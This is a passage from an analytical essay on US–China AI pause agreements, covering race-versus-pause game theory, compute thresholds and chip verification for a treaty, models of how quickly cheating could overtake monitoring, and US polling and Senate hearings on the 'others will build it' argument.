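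In the model, the state that is behind is harder to persuade to pause than the leader. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. The follower can then raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses. If *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader should pause whatever the follower does, and the follower should race. Scott Alexander's fictional supporter of a pause thought the opposite, that China had more reason than America to accept one because it was losing.

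### Why they might race anyway

Roussel and colleagues assume that both states see the same level of danger. Real leaders may disagree, and then the less worried one can decide the outcome. If one government puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the other at 15%, the first will race. The second would have accepted a mutual pause, but because it expects its rival to race, it does better by racing too.

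Even two governments that are worried about AI may race if they don't trust each other, because in an assurance game a race is as stable as a pause. They may also misjudge who is ahead, and each could believe it would win a confrontation. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that a government might not know that an enemy had already broken into its systems.

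Pausing is also more attractive in the model than a long ban would be, because a state that pauses can still win the whole prize later, with a perfectly safe system. Under a ban that might last decades, today's leaders would never see the prize, and nobody can promise them that the eventual system will be safe. Roussel and colleagues also leave out elections and additional countries, and they expect that more competitors would make a pause harder to sustain.

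Some argue that governments increasingly see AI as dangerous. Their evidence includes President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley, and the safety institutes that several governments have since founded. But this concern can fade. Ansari notes that the American order lasted only until January 2025, when a new one revoked it.

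Rendall and colleagues think an AI race endangers a country because its rival might overtake it, the competition might start a war, or people might lose control of AI. They say China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint to beat China could push China into racing.

### What Washington and Beijing have done so far

The dialogue that Bessent described in November covers testing practices and serious incidents, not limits on development. It could still matter for a later agreement, because a government that learned of alarming behaviour in its rival's models, or had to report some in its own, might raise its estimate of the danger. In the table above, raising that estimate from 5% to 15% is enough to make a pause a possible outcome instead of a race.

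Chinese officials and analysts, however, have treated the American slowdown debate as a dispute about power. In the September article by Qi, the trade researcher Li Yong calls the warnings about runaway AI a "packaged narrative" that protects investors. Another trade researcher, Zhou Mi, says Americans expect others to treat them the way Americans would treat others, and calls for coordination between the major economies. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to the debate by condemning "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

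State media chose these voices, so they are better evidence of Beijing's public position than of what its leaders privately believe about the risk. But the suspicion has some basis. Amodei wants to slow American companies while denying China chips and stopping it from copying American models. The Chinese government can reasonably conclude that the purpose is to keep China behind. To find out whether China would accept a pause, American negotiators would probably first have to offer limits on their own companies that China could check, and perhaps some relief from chip controls.

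### What an agreement might contain

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) make the most detailed proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead the agreement through a joint council and use security guarantees, access to computing and, if necessary, sanctions to bring in other countries. Scher and colleagues expect an American pause without China to gain about six months, and a pause by the two countries alone to last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett examines the breakdown of this kind of international agreement.

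They would sort training runs by size:

| Training compute (operations) | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Forbidden |

This limit is so strict that nobody could train another model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. People could still use R1 and other existing models.

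To enforce the thresholds, intelligence agencies and police would search for existing AI chips, and inspectors would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s outside a monitored data centre. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000. If each does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, 16 of them would take 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach the upper one. An owner who obeyed the chip limit could therefore break the approval rule quite easily, but would find it much harder to break the outright ban.

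The agreement would also forbid some research, because better methods would make the thresholds less effective. Scher and colleagues would ban work on more capable general systems but allow specialised uses such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would check that approved training runs used only known methods, because a new method would be a sign of forbidden research.

Countries that stayed outside the agreement would face export controls and sanctions. If those failed, members could use other means to disrupt a project. In the worst case, this might mean the war that critics of an indefinite ban fear. The restrictions would last until researchers had spent years successfully solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and experts agreed that their methods would work for superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say this might take decades.

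They acknowledge that America would give up its lead, that inspections might expose secrets, and that a government could abuse its new powers over researchers and computing. They also accept that neither government is worried enough to sign an agreement, so they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding limits later.

### What inspectors could see of the chips

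Large data centres are relatively easy to find because they draw a great deal of power and give off heat that satellites can detect. Inspectors can also visit them. Ansari finds no technical obstacle to such visits, though they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous coverage.

It is harder to tell what the chips inside a data centre are doing. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Software that analyses signs such as power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But the customers in such tests were not trying to hide anything, and Ansari says nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who are. Electricity use alone is not enough to distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation, and nobody has published a false-alarm rate.

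Ansari sorted 20 hardware measures by how close they are to use, and Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check limits on research, some of them easy to introduce and others in need of much more development. Together they give this picture:

| What inspectors want to know | What they can use today | What still needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Site visits, trade records, intelligence | A global chip register, chips that can prove their location |
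| How much computing has taken place | Cloud companies' records, electricity use | Tamper-resistant meters on chips |
| Whether chips are training a model or running one | Software that classifies the work, if the owner cooperates | Proof that covers a whole data centre without exposing trade secrets |
| Whether anyone is doing forbidden research | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Reliable automated review of code and of how people use AI models |

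Location checks on chips are among the verification methods closest to being ready. A chip can exchange coded messages with computers at known places, and since no signal travels faster than light, the delay in its replies can be used to calculate the farthest away it could be. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such computers would cost less than a million dollars over several years.

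Tamper-resistant meters of a chip's computation are much further off. The H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to help engineers find faults, not to resist tampering by the chip's owner. Its secure mode can attest to what a single chip is running, but frontier training uses thousands of chips at once.

Ansari argues that the devices don't have to be tamper-proof. A state with a good laboratory could probably tamper with a few chips, but tampering with thousands would be very expensive. It may be enough for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find, which is also how nuclear inspection works. Some proposals would also let governments switch chips off remotely. Countries that import their chips are unlikely to accept that, because it would give chip-producing states, above all the United States, power over their economies.

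Until better devices exist, an agreement would depend on inspectors who can enter data centres whenever they need to. That might be enough for a rule on very large training runs, but governments would have to let a rival's inspectors into some of their most sensitive sites. Sacks's claim that "we can't verify" is therefore too pessimistic for large, known data centres, though closer to the truth for small, hidden ones.

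### What inspectors could see of the research

Research on AI methods can be much harder to detect than a big training run. Scher cites an earlier analysis by Barnett of the methods that Meta and DeepSeek used in two of their models. Developers had discovered about half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100s provide, which is half of what the proposed agreement would let anyone own without monitoring. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small.

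Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, however, so a secret group would eventually need more chips to learn which of its methods work at scale. Inspectors could notice the new methods in the training code if the group tried them in a monitored data centre, but they could not catch a group that both discovered and used its methods on hidden chips.

For now, AI research also depends on people, who could report cheating. Scher estimates that tens of thousands at most have the skills to advance frontier AI. He suggests paying whistleblowers and offering them and their families asylum. America's financial regulator already pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview researchers, as the treaty on chemical weapons already allows, and work full-time inside AI companies, as American nuclear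 inspectors have done at power plants since 1978.

These methods need little new technology, but they can be slow and can miss cheating. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, employed far more people than a secret AI project would need, yet it stayed hidden for about 15 years. The chemical weapons treaty lets members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but none has ever done so. Such a right may do little to deter or detect cheating if governments consider it too provocative to use.

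The law itself would discourage many researchers and investors. Scher guesses that work on frontier AI would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but he calls this speculative. The estimate also assumes that governments want their citizens to obey, whereas a state secretly running its own project would protect its researchers from prosecution.

Automation would remove much of this protection. If AI systems can do the research, a secret project needs chips but hardly any people, and AI systems are much less likely than people to defect. Scher notes that inspectors would face fewer objections to closely monitoring AI systems than to monitoring people, but they can do this only on chips they know about. He concludes that small secret data centres are the hardest problem, and he is unsure how well countries could verify limits on research.

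The timing of an agreement is important because it affects how inspectors could detect cheating. If the agreement began before AI systems could do most AI research, inspectors could use whistleblowers and interviews as well as chip counts, but if it began later, they would have to rely almost entirely on finding the chips.

### How long monitoring would be good enough

The proposed agreement would leave existing chips in place so that people could keep using today's models. Scher and colleagues admit that this would let a country that broke the agreement move fast, whereas rebuilding the chips and factories after a general shutdown might take a decade or more.

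Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how the time for a response would shrink during a pause. He assumes that installed computing power *K* continues to double every six months, so after *t* months it is

*K*(*t*) = *K*<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>*t*/6</sup>.

The leader's progress again depends on research productivity and the square root of research compute. Capability runs from 0 at the start of Gan's 18-month scenario to 1 at its end, and productivity rises tenfold on the way. For the follower, Gan adds a second source of progress:

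follower's progress per month = its own research + *δ* × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The last term represents diffusion, which is large when the follower is far behind and falls to zero when the follower catches up. Gan starts the follower six months behind and assumes it needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops. Both figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project. To fit them, diffusion must close about 10.6% of the gap every month and initially supply 81% of the follower's progress.

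Suppose both countries pause and the follower secretly resumes. If it resumes at the start of the pause, the leader has 12 months to discover this and respond before it loses its lead. If it resumes after a year, the leader has 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. The time shrinks because the follower has more chips by then and would make faster progress, even though neither country's models improved during the pause.

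Gan then asks whether monitoring can deter cheating on terms both countries will accept. In his example, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country and a race is worth 1. A country that cheats without being caught in time gets 3.2, but if its rival finds out in time and resumes development, the race resumes and the cheater gets only 1. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%, because its expected payoff then falls to 2.5.

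If monitoring produces an average of *m* discoveries a month and the response window is *w* months, the chance of timely discovery is

1 − e<sup>−*mw*</sup>.

As *w* shrinks, *m* has to rise to keep that chance at 32%. Enough monitoring costs each country 0.86 at the start, 1.20 after a year and 1.80 after two. The pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so at some point both countries would rather abandon it than pay. In the example this happens after 18.9 months. The other dates depend on what changes:

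| Change to the example | Month when the agreement stops being worth its cost |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Not before 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth it |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never worth it |

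If monitoring is cheaper, the agreement lasts until too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a cheating state to catch up before the leader resumes development on schedule.

In the last row, China closes the gap in computing power before an agreement begins. It could then catch up after cheating in 4.4 months instead of 12, so inspectors would have to detect cheating much sooner. People who hope for a treaty therefore have a reason to want one while American chips still dominate, although China may prefer to wait until the gap has closed.

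An agreement also does the most good when the pause is longer. In Gan's scenario, an unrestrained race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. The risk falls to 29% if the leader pauses alone for 12 months and does safety research, and is only slightly lower, at 27%, if both countries pause for 12 months. The leader can't pause alone for longer without being overtaken, but the two countries can pause together for 24 months, which lowers the risk to 7%. This reduction depends on whether the first country to finish can remove the danger from the other's AI. If it can't, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is still 79%.

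### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan's result that the response window shrinks is more reliable than any of his dates. His payoffs and monitoring cost are illustrative, and he says no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and strategic control. The payoffs also assume less danger than the rest of his scenario. Under the scenario's own risks, a race is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather be overtaken than restart. Its threat to restart therefore deters nobody until safety research makes a race more survivable, and the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If unrestrained development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the threat is believable from the beginning, but the pause is worth so little that the agreement lasts only a few days.

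A 32% chance of discovery may deter a government that calculates exactly as Gan supposes, but a government that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of getting away with it. A 32% chance is also far below the near certainty that Amodei demands. Under Gan's assumptions, a 90% chance of timely discovery would cost each country about 5.2 at the start, more than three times what it gains from the pause. Better monitoring would have to become far cheaper before an agreement could meet that standard.

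Two other assumptions probably make Gan's estimate of the catch-up time too short. One is that the secret programme can use all the computing power that the follower would normally devote to research. Under an agreement like the one from Scher and colleagues, most of those chips would be in monitored data centres, and a government that suddenly used them all for training would be easy to catch. If the secret programme had only a quarter of the chips, its research would proceed at half speed. In the simpler version of Gan's model, with constant research speeds, that lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to about 16.

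Gan also counts the leader as the loser as soon as the follower passes its frozen models. But in his scenario, a follower that cheats from the beginning still finishes second. Once ahead, it has nobody to copy, and the leader reaches the final level first, in month 39.6, even if it waits the full 36 months before restarting. Cheating therefore decides the race only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example to disable the leader's systems.

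An agreement could also limit the production of new chips, which would directly slow the growth in compute that shortens the response window. The proposal by Scher and colleagues would track new chips but let companies keep making them. A production cap would hurt ordinary AI users and the companies that serve them, so negotiators would have to weigh that harm against more intensive inspections.

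If states let compute grow during a pause, they cannot keep the same standard for detecting cheating throughout. In Gan's example, inspectors who take ten months to discover cheating would be in time at the start, but a year later, the follower would overtake the leader before inspectors caught the cheating. Gan suggests making the standard stricter over time or resuming development earlier. His test case, the AI Futures Project's plan, calls for a five-year pause from 2035 to 2040, so inspections would have to become much faster or much cheaper during the pause.

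## Whether the argument changes what voters and legislators support

An American president who wanted an agreement with China would also need support at home, where the argument that somebody will build the technology anyway could mean fewer votes for the agreement.

### What Americans choose when a poll mentions China

In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and America's lead over China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority chose stricter rules. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats and independents, but more of them wanted regulation than opposed it. In March 2025, a majority of 2,299 voters also preferred stricter rules at home, even if American companies became less competitive.

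In the 2025 survey, a majority of these voters also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress. They may still put safety first partly because many expect AI to make their lives worse, and so have little to lose if it arrives later. In February 2026, 70% of 1,741 voters told Change Research that AI would make their lives somewhat or very different within five years, and more of them expected a change for the worse (43%) than for the better (25%).

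Other pollsters have found that large majorities favour caution. Gallup reported in 2025 that 80% of adults would keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 poll in which 8 in 10 voters favoured careful development and 2 in 10 favoured rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China.

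Poll wording can influence whether people choose caution or speed. In June 2024, TIME published a poll by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI. In the poll, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be first. But the question described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against America, which made rogue actors a reason for caution.

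Trump's warnings that a slowdown would help China had not made most people comfortable with the pace of AI by autumn 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September poll of 2,140 adults in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly under half said the same about competing with China. It also quotes a Utah teacher who could not see why Americans should say, "Well, they're doing it, so we have to do it."

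A Quinnipiac University poll from about the same time offered more choices. El Balad reported in Arabic (*86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*) that 30% of respondents wanted to pause the development of powerful AI until people could assess its safety, 47% wanted to slow it down, 14% wanted to keep the present pace and 5% wanted to speed it up. Although 81% put safety ahead of leading the innovation race, 69% thought it important to keep competing with China.

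CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, which CBS attributes partly to a widespread belief that America must develop it faster than China. If CBS is right, the argument may move some people from supporting a pause to supporting a slowdown, as Amodei does. But CBS inferred this motive from answers to separate questions. Respondents also expected medical breakthroughs from AI, which could be reason enough not to stop it.

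Many Americans don't think their country is ahead in AI. In June, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 36% of 3,488 adults thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12% thought America was. Some people who think China is ahead may conclude that America would lose nothing by pausing, and others that it needs to hurry. Pew also found that 54% of Republicans but only 34% of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for America to lead.

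Survey questions that make people choose between safety and speed mostly test the self-defeat claim, because respondents must decide whether to risk America's position to make AI safer. If the futility claim is right, restrictions would not make AI safer, so people who would accept falling behind China in return for safer AI might not support them.

### How the alternatives affect support for a ban

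AIPI asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 to choose between pairs of policies. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives these results:

| Choice | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

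The ban would have stopped companies from building systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, so it was really a pause. Three times as many people chose it over no regulation as chose it over mandatory standards. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. This rule is milder than the ban, since it would allow some improvement on today's models, and it is also easier to agree with one attractive statement than to choose it over another.

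That helps explain why polls on a pause differ so much. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports strong support for a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. Yet only 30% chose a pause in the Quinnipiac poll, which also offered a slowdown. Opponents of a pause might therefore win more voters if they offered mandatory safety tests as an alternative than if they warned about China.

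Mentioning that some people disagree seems to make less difference. In April 2023, soon after an open letter called for a six-month pause, *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) found 51% of adults in favour of a pause and 25% against. YouGov had just found 58–61% in favour. Elsey and Moss suggest the difference may be due to their more neutral wording, which included the view of technology leaders who opposed the letter. But one of YouGov's three wordings also included a short statement of opposition, and 60% still supported a pause.

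Voters are more divided over working with other countries, which a joint pause would require. In May 2026, Fox News (2026) found that 51% wanted America to coordinate AI rules with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination and six in ten Republicans opposed it. AIPI found that 55% supported international coordination, and that 72% of Republicans supported export controls, compared with 61% of Democrats. So the usual reply to the China argument, that China would have to pause too, may not reassure the voters who worry most about China.

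### Expecting advanced AI and still wanting a pause

Some people want a pause even though they expect someone to build advanced AI. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports Bryson Gillette's survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 open letter. In the survey, 75% expected somebody to develop AI as capable as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and 67% expected superhuman AI. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Since the 75% and the two-thirds add up to about 140%, at least about four in ten respondents must both expect expert-level AI and support a pause.

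A person can consistently expect AI to arrive eventually and want it to arrive later or in a safer form. The survey included no question about whether a holdout would make a pause useless, so it is only indirect evidence about the futility claim.

The survey also tested how much people knew about what AI can already do. Among the most knowledgeable group, 86% thought expert-level AI was likely, compared with 59% of the least knowledgeable. The most knowledgeable group was also more likely to support strong regulation, whereas one would expect less support if believing that AI is coming discouraged people from wanting rules. But knowledgeable people were also more worried about the risks, which could hide a discouraging effect. The pattern may not extend to a pause, which was among the three most popular policies in the least knowledgeable group but not in the most knowledgeable.

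### Testing a message on some people and not others

Measuring the argument's effect on opinion requires an experiment that randomly assigns some respondents to read it. A poll that mentions China to every respondent can't show how much the mention changed their answers. Comparing it with a poll that leaves China out doesn't isolate the effect either, because the two polls usually differ in other ways.

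Battiston, Boffa and colleagues ran an experiment of this type on other messages about AI (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). In late 2024, they recruited 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a fictional politician's statement that automation and AI would raise productivity and create jobs, others read that these technologies would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and a third group read a mixture of the two. A control group read nothing.

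In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The optimistic statement lowered this by 2.6 percentage points, the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7, and the mixed one raised it by 4.0. If the "others will build it" argument had the same effect as the optimistic statement, support would fall to about 61%, which is still a clear majority.

However, none of the statements made that argument. The optimistic one came closest, since it promised policies to keep the country at the cutting edge, but it was mainly about the economy. A warning about national security might affect people more. "Intervention" in this experiment could also mean education or help for workers, and someone might support those while opposing any limit on AI development.

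Reading a single statement is also very different from living through a political campaign, in which people hear the same warning for months. Support for an unfamiliar policy may fall once its opponents start to spend money. In one study, almost half of American adults said they supported a ban on factory farming, but a replication by other researchers found support closer to 15%. Support for an AI pause is probably firmer than this comparison suggests, because most respondents eat meat from factory farms, whereas a pause would let them keep using today's AI. Elsey and Moss still warned that people might be giving "pseudo-opinions" on a subject they had barely considered. In 2023, 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives.

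Even people with real opinions may not act on them. Battiston and colleagues let participants sign a petition on Change.org. Almost 43% said they intended to sign, but only about 3% did. The optimistic and mixed statements also made people about three percentage points less willing to sign. The mixed statement therefore increased demand for intervention but made people less willing to campaign for it, so measuring only opinions would have missed part of its effect.

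To test the "others will build it" argument, a researcher could show one group the futility claim, another the self-defeat claim and a third neither, then ask all three about a pause by America alone and a joint pause with China. If about half of people support a pause and an argument lowers support by three percentage points, each group needs roughly 4,400 people for an 80% chance of detecting the change. The polls described above each had about 1,000 to 3,500 respondents, so they could easily have missed an effect of this size even if half the respondents had been randomly chosen to see the argument.

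### What senators heard and said

The evidence on legislators comes from what they say in public. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied 15 hours of recordings from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She sorted passages from them into themes. She counts ten of 16 participants as representing the technology industry, but says elsewhere that 21 people testified.

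One theme was that nobody can stop AI. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle" because developers had published the algorithms and anyone could send software around the world instantly. Altman said OpenAI could either release its technology gradually, giving society time to adjust, or build a very powerful system in secret and release it all at once. Leach objects that Altman left out the option of not building it, though she accepts that he never explicitly called AI inevitable.

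Some senators made similar remarks. Cory Booker said "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle". Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared AI to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. Leach concludes that a belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to dismiss laws that would slow AI development.

The order of the hearings makes it harder to trace these views to the industry's testimony. Booker mentioned the genie at the first hearing, but Dally did not testify until the third. Blumenthal made his comment at the second hearing, where two of the three witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the open letter calling for a pause. Senators may have heard the idea from companies outside the hearings or reached it themselves. Blumenthal's comparison to a gold rush without rules also supports a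 different conclusion from Leach's, since Congress could respond by writing rules.

Another theme was national competition. Dally urged senators to weigh the risks of AI against the need to preserve America's lead. Senator Chris Coons worried that China was building AI to strengthen Communist Party values and wanted America to promote AI that supports democracy and open markets. Leach notices a contradiction in how industry witnesses described AI, as inevitable but also so fragile that strict rules might stop its progress. Witnesses could avoid the contradiction by making the self-defeat claim, that AI is unstoppable worldwide but American law could hold back American companies.

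Leach cannot show that the argument changed any votes, because she did not measure votes or compare these senators with others who had not heard the testimony. The senators might already have opposed a pause when the hearings began. Leach sorted the passages alone and deliberately looked for ideas that served the industry. She gives typical examples of senators agreeing with witnesses but does not count how often senators objected.

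### Why legislators might respond differently from voters

Technology executives were using the argument long before Trump did. Vox's 2023 article *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* quotes Altman telling Americans to "cheer on the success of OpenAI" rather than that of authoritarian governments. In a poll that year, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. Jack Clark of Anthropic saw this as "a divergence between elite opinion and popular opinion".

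Pollsters usually ask voters what they want, while legislators also have to judge whether a bill can pass and whether it would work. Blumenthal's remark about a pause was a prediction, and he could have made it even if he wanted a pause. Such predictions can also come true because people believe them. A senator who thinks a pause has no chance will work on another bill instead, and colleagues will then see even less support for a pause.

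Trust might also affect support for restrictions. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey and found that Americans who trusted AI companies were less likely to support restrictions, while those who trusted the government were more likely to. These results don't establish that trust causes the difference. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. Legislators who rely on executives for technical advice may trust them more than the public does, but Bullock and colleagues did not survey legislators.

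A legislator has more to lose from a mistake than a person answering a poll does. If Congress paused AI and China then took the lead, opponents could name everyone who had voted for the pause, whereas if Congress did nothing and an AI system caused a disaster, the blame would be spread widely, including to the company that built it. A legislator who thinks about re-election could therefore be persuaded by the claim that a pause would defeat itself, even if they thought that outcome unlikely.

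Voters put little pressure on either party to act differently. Labow reports that 23% of adults trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% trust the Republicans more and 39% trust neither. Battiston and colleagues think the drop in people's willingness to sign petitions may help explain why politicians avoid the subject.

Some legislators may oppose restrictions for other reasons, such as a dislike of regulation, and mention China because that argument sounds more urgent. Evidence that China is falling behind would not change these legislators' votes. Researchers could look for legislators who changed their position after learning how fast China was advancing, or could work with congressional staff to send different briefings to randomly chosen offices before a vote.
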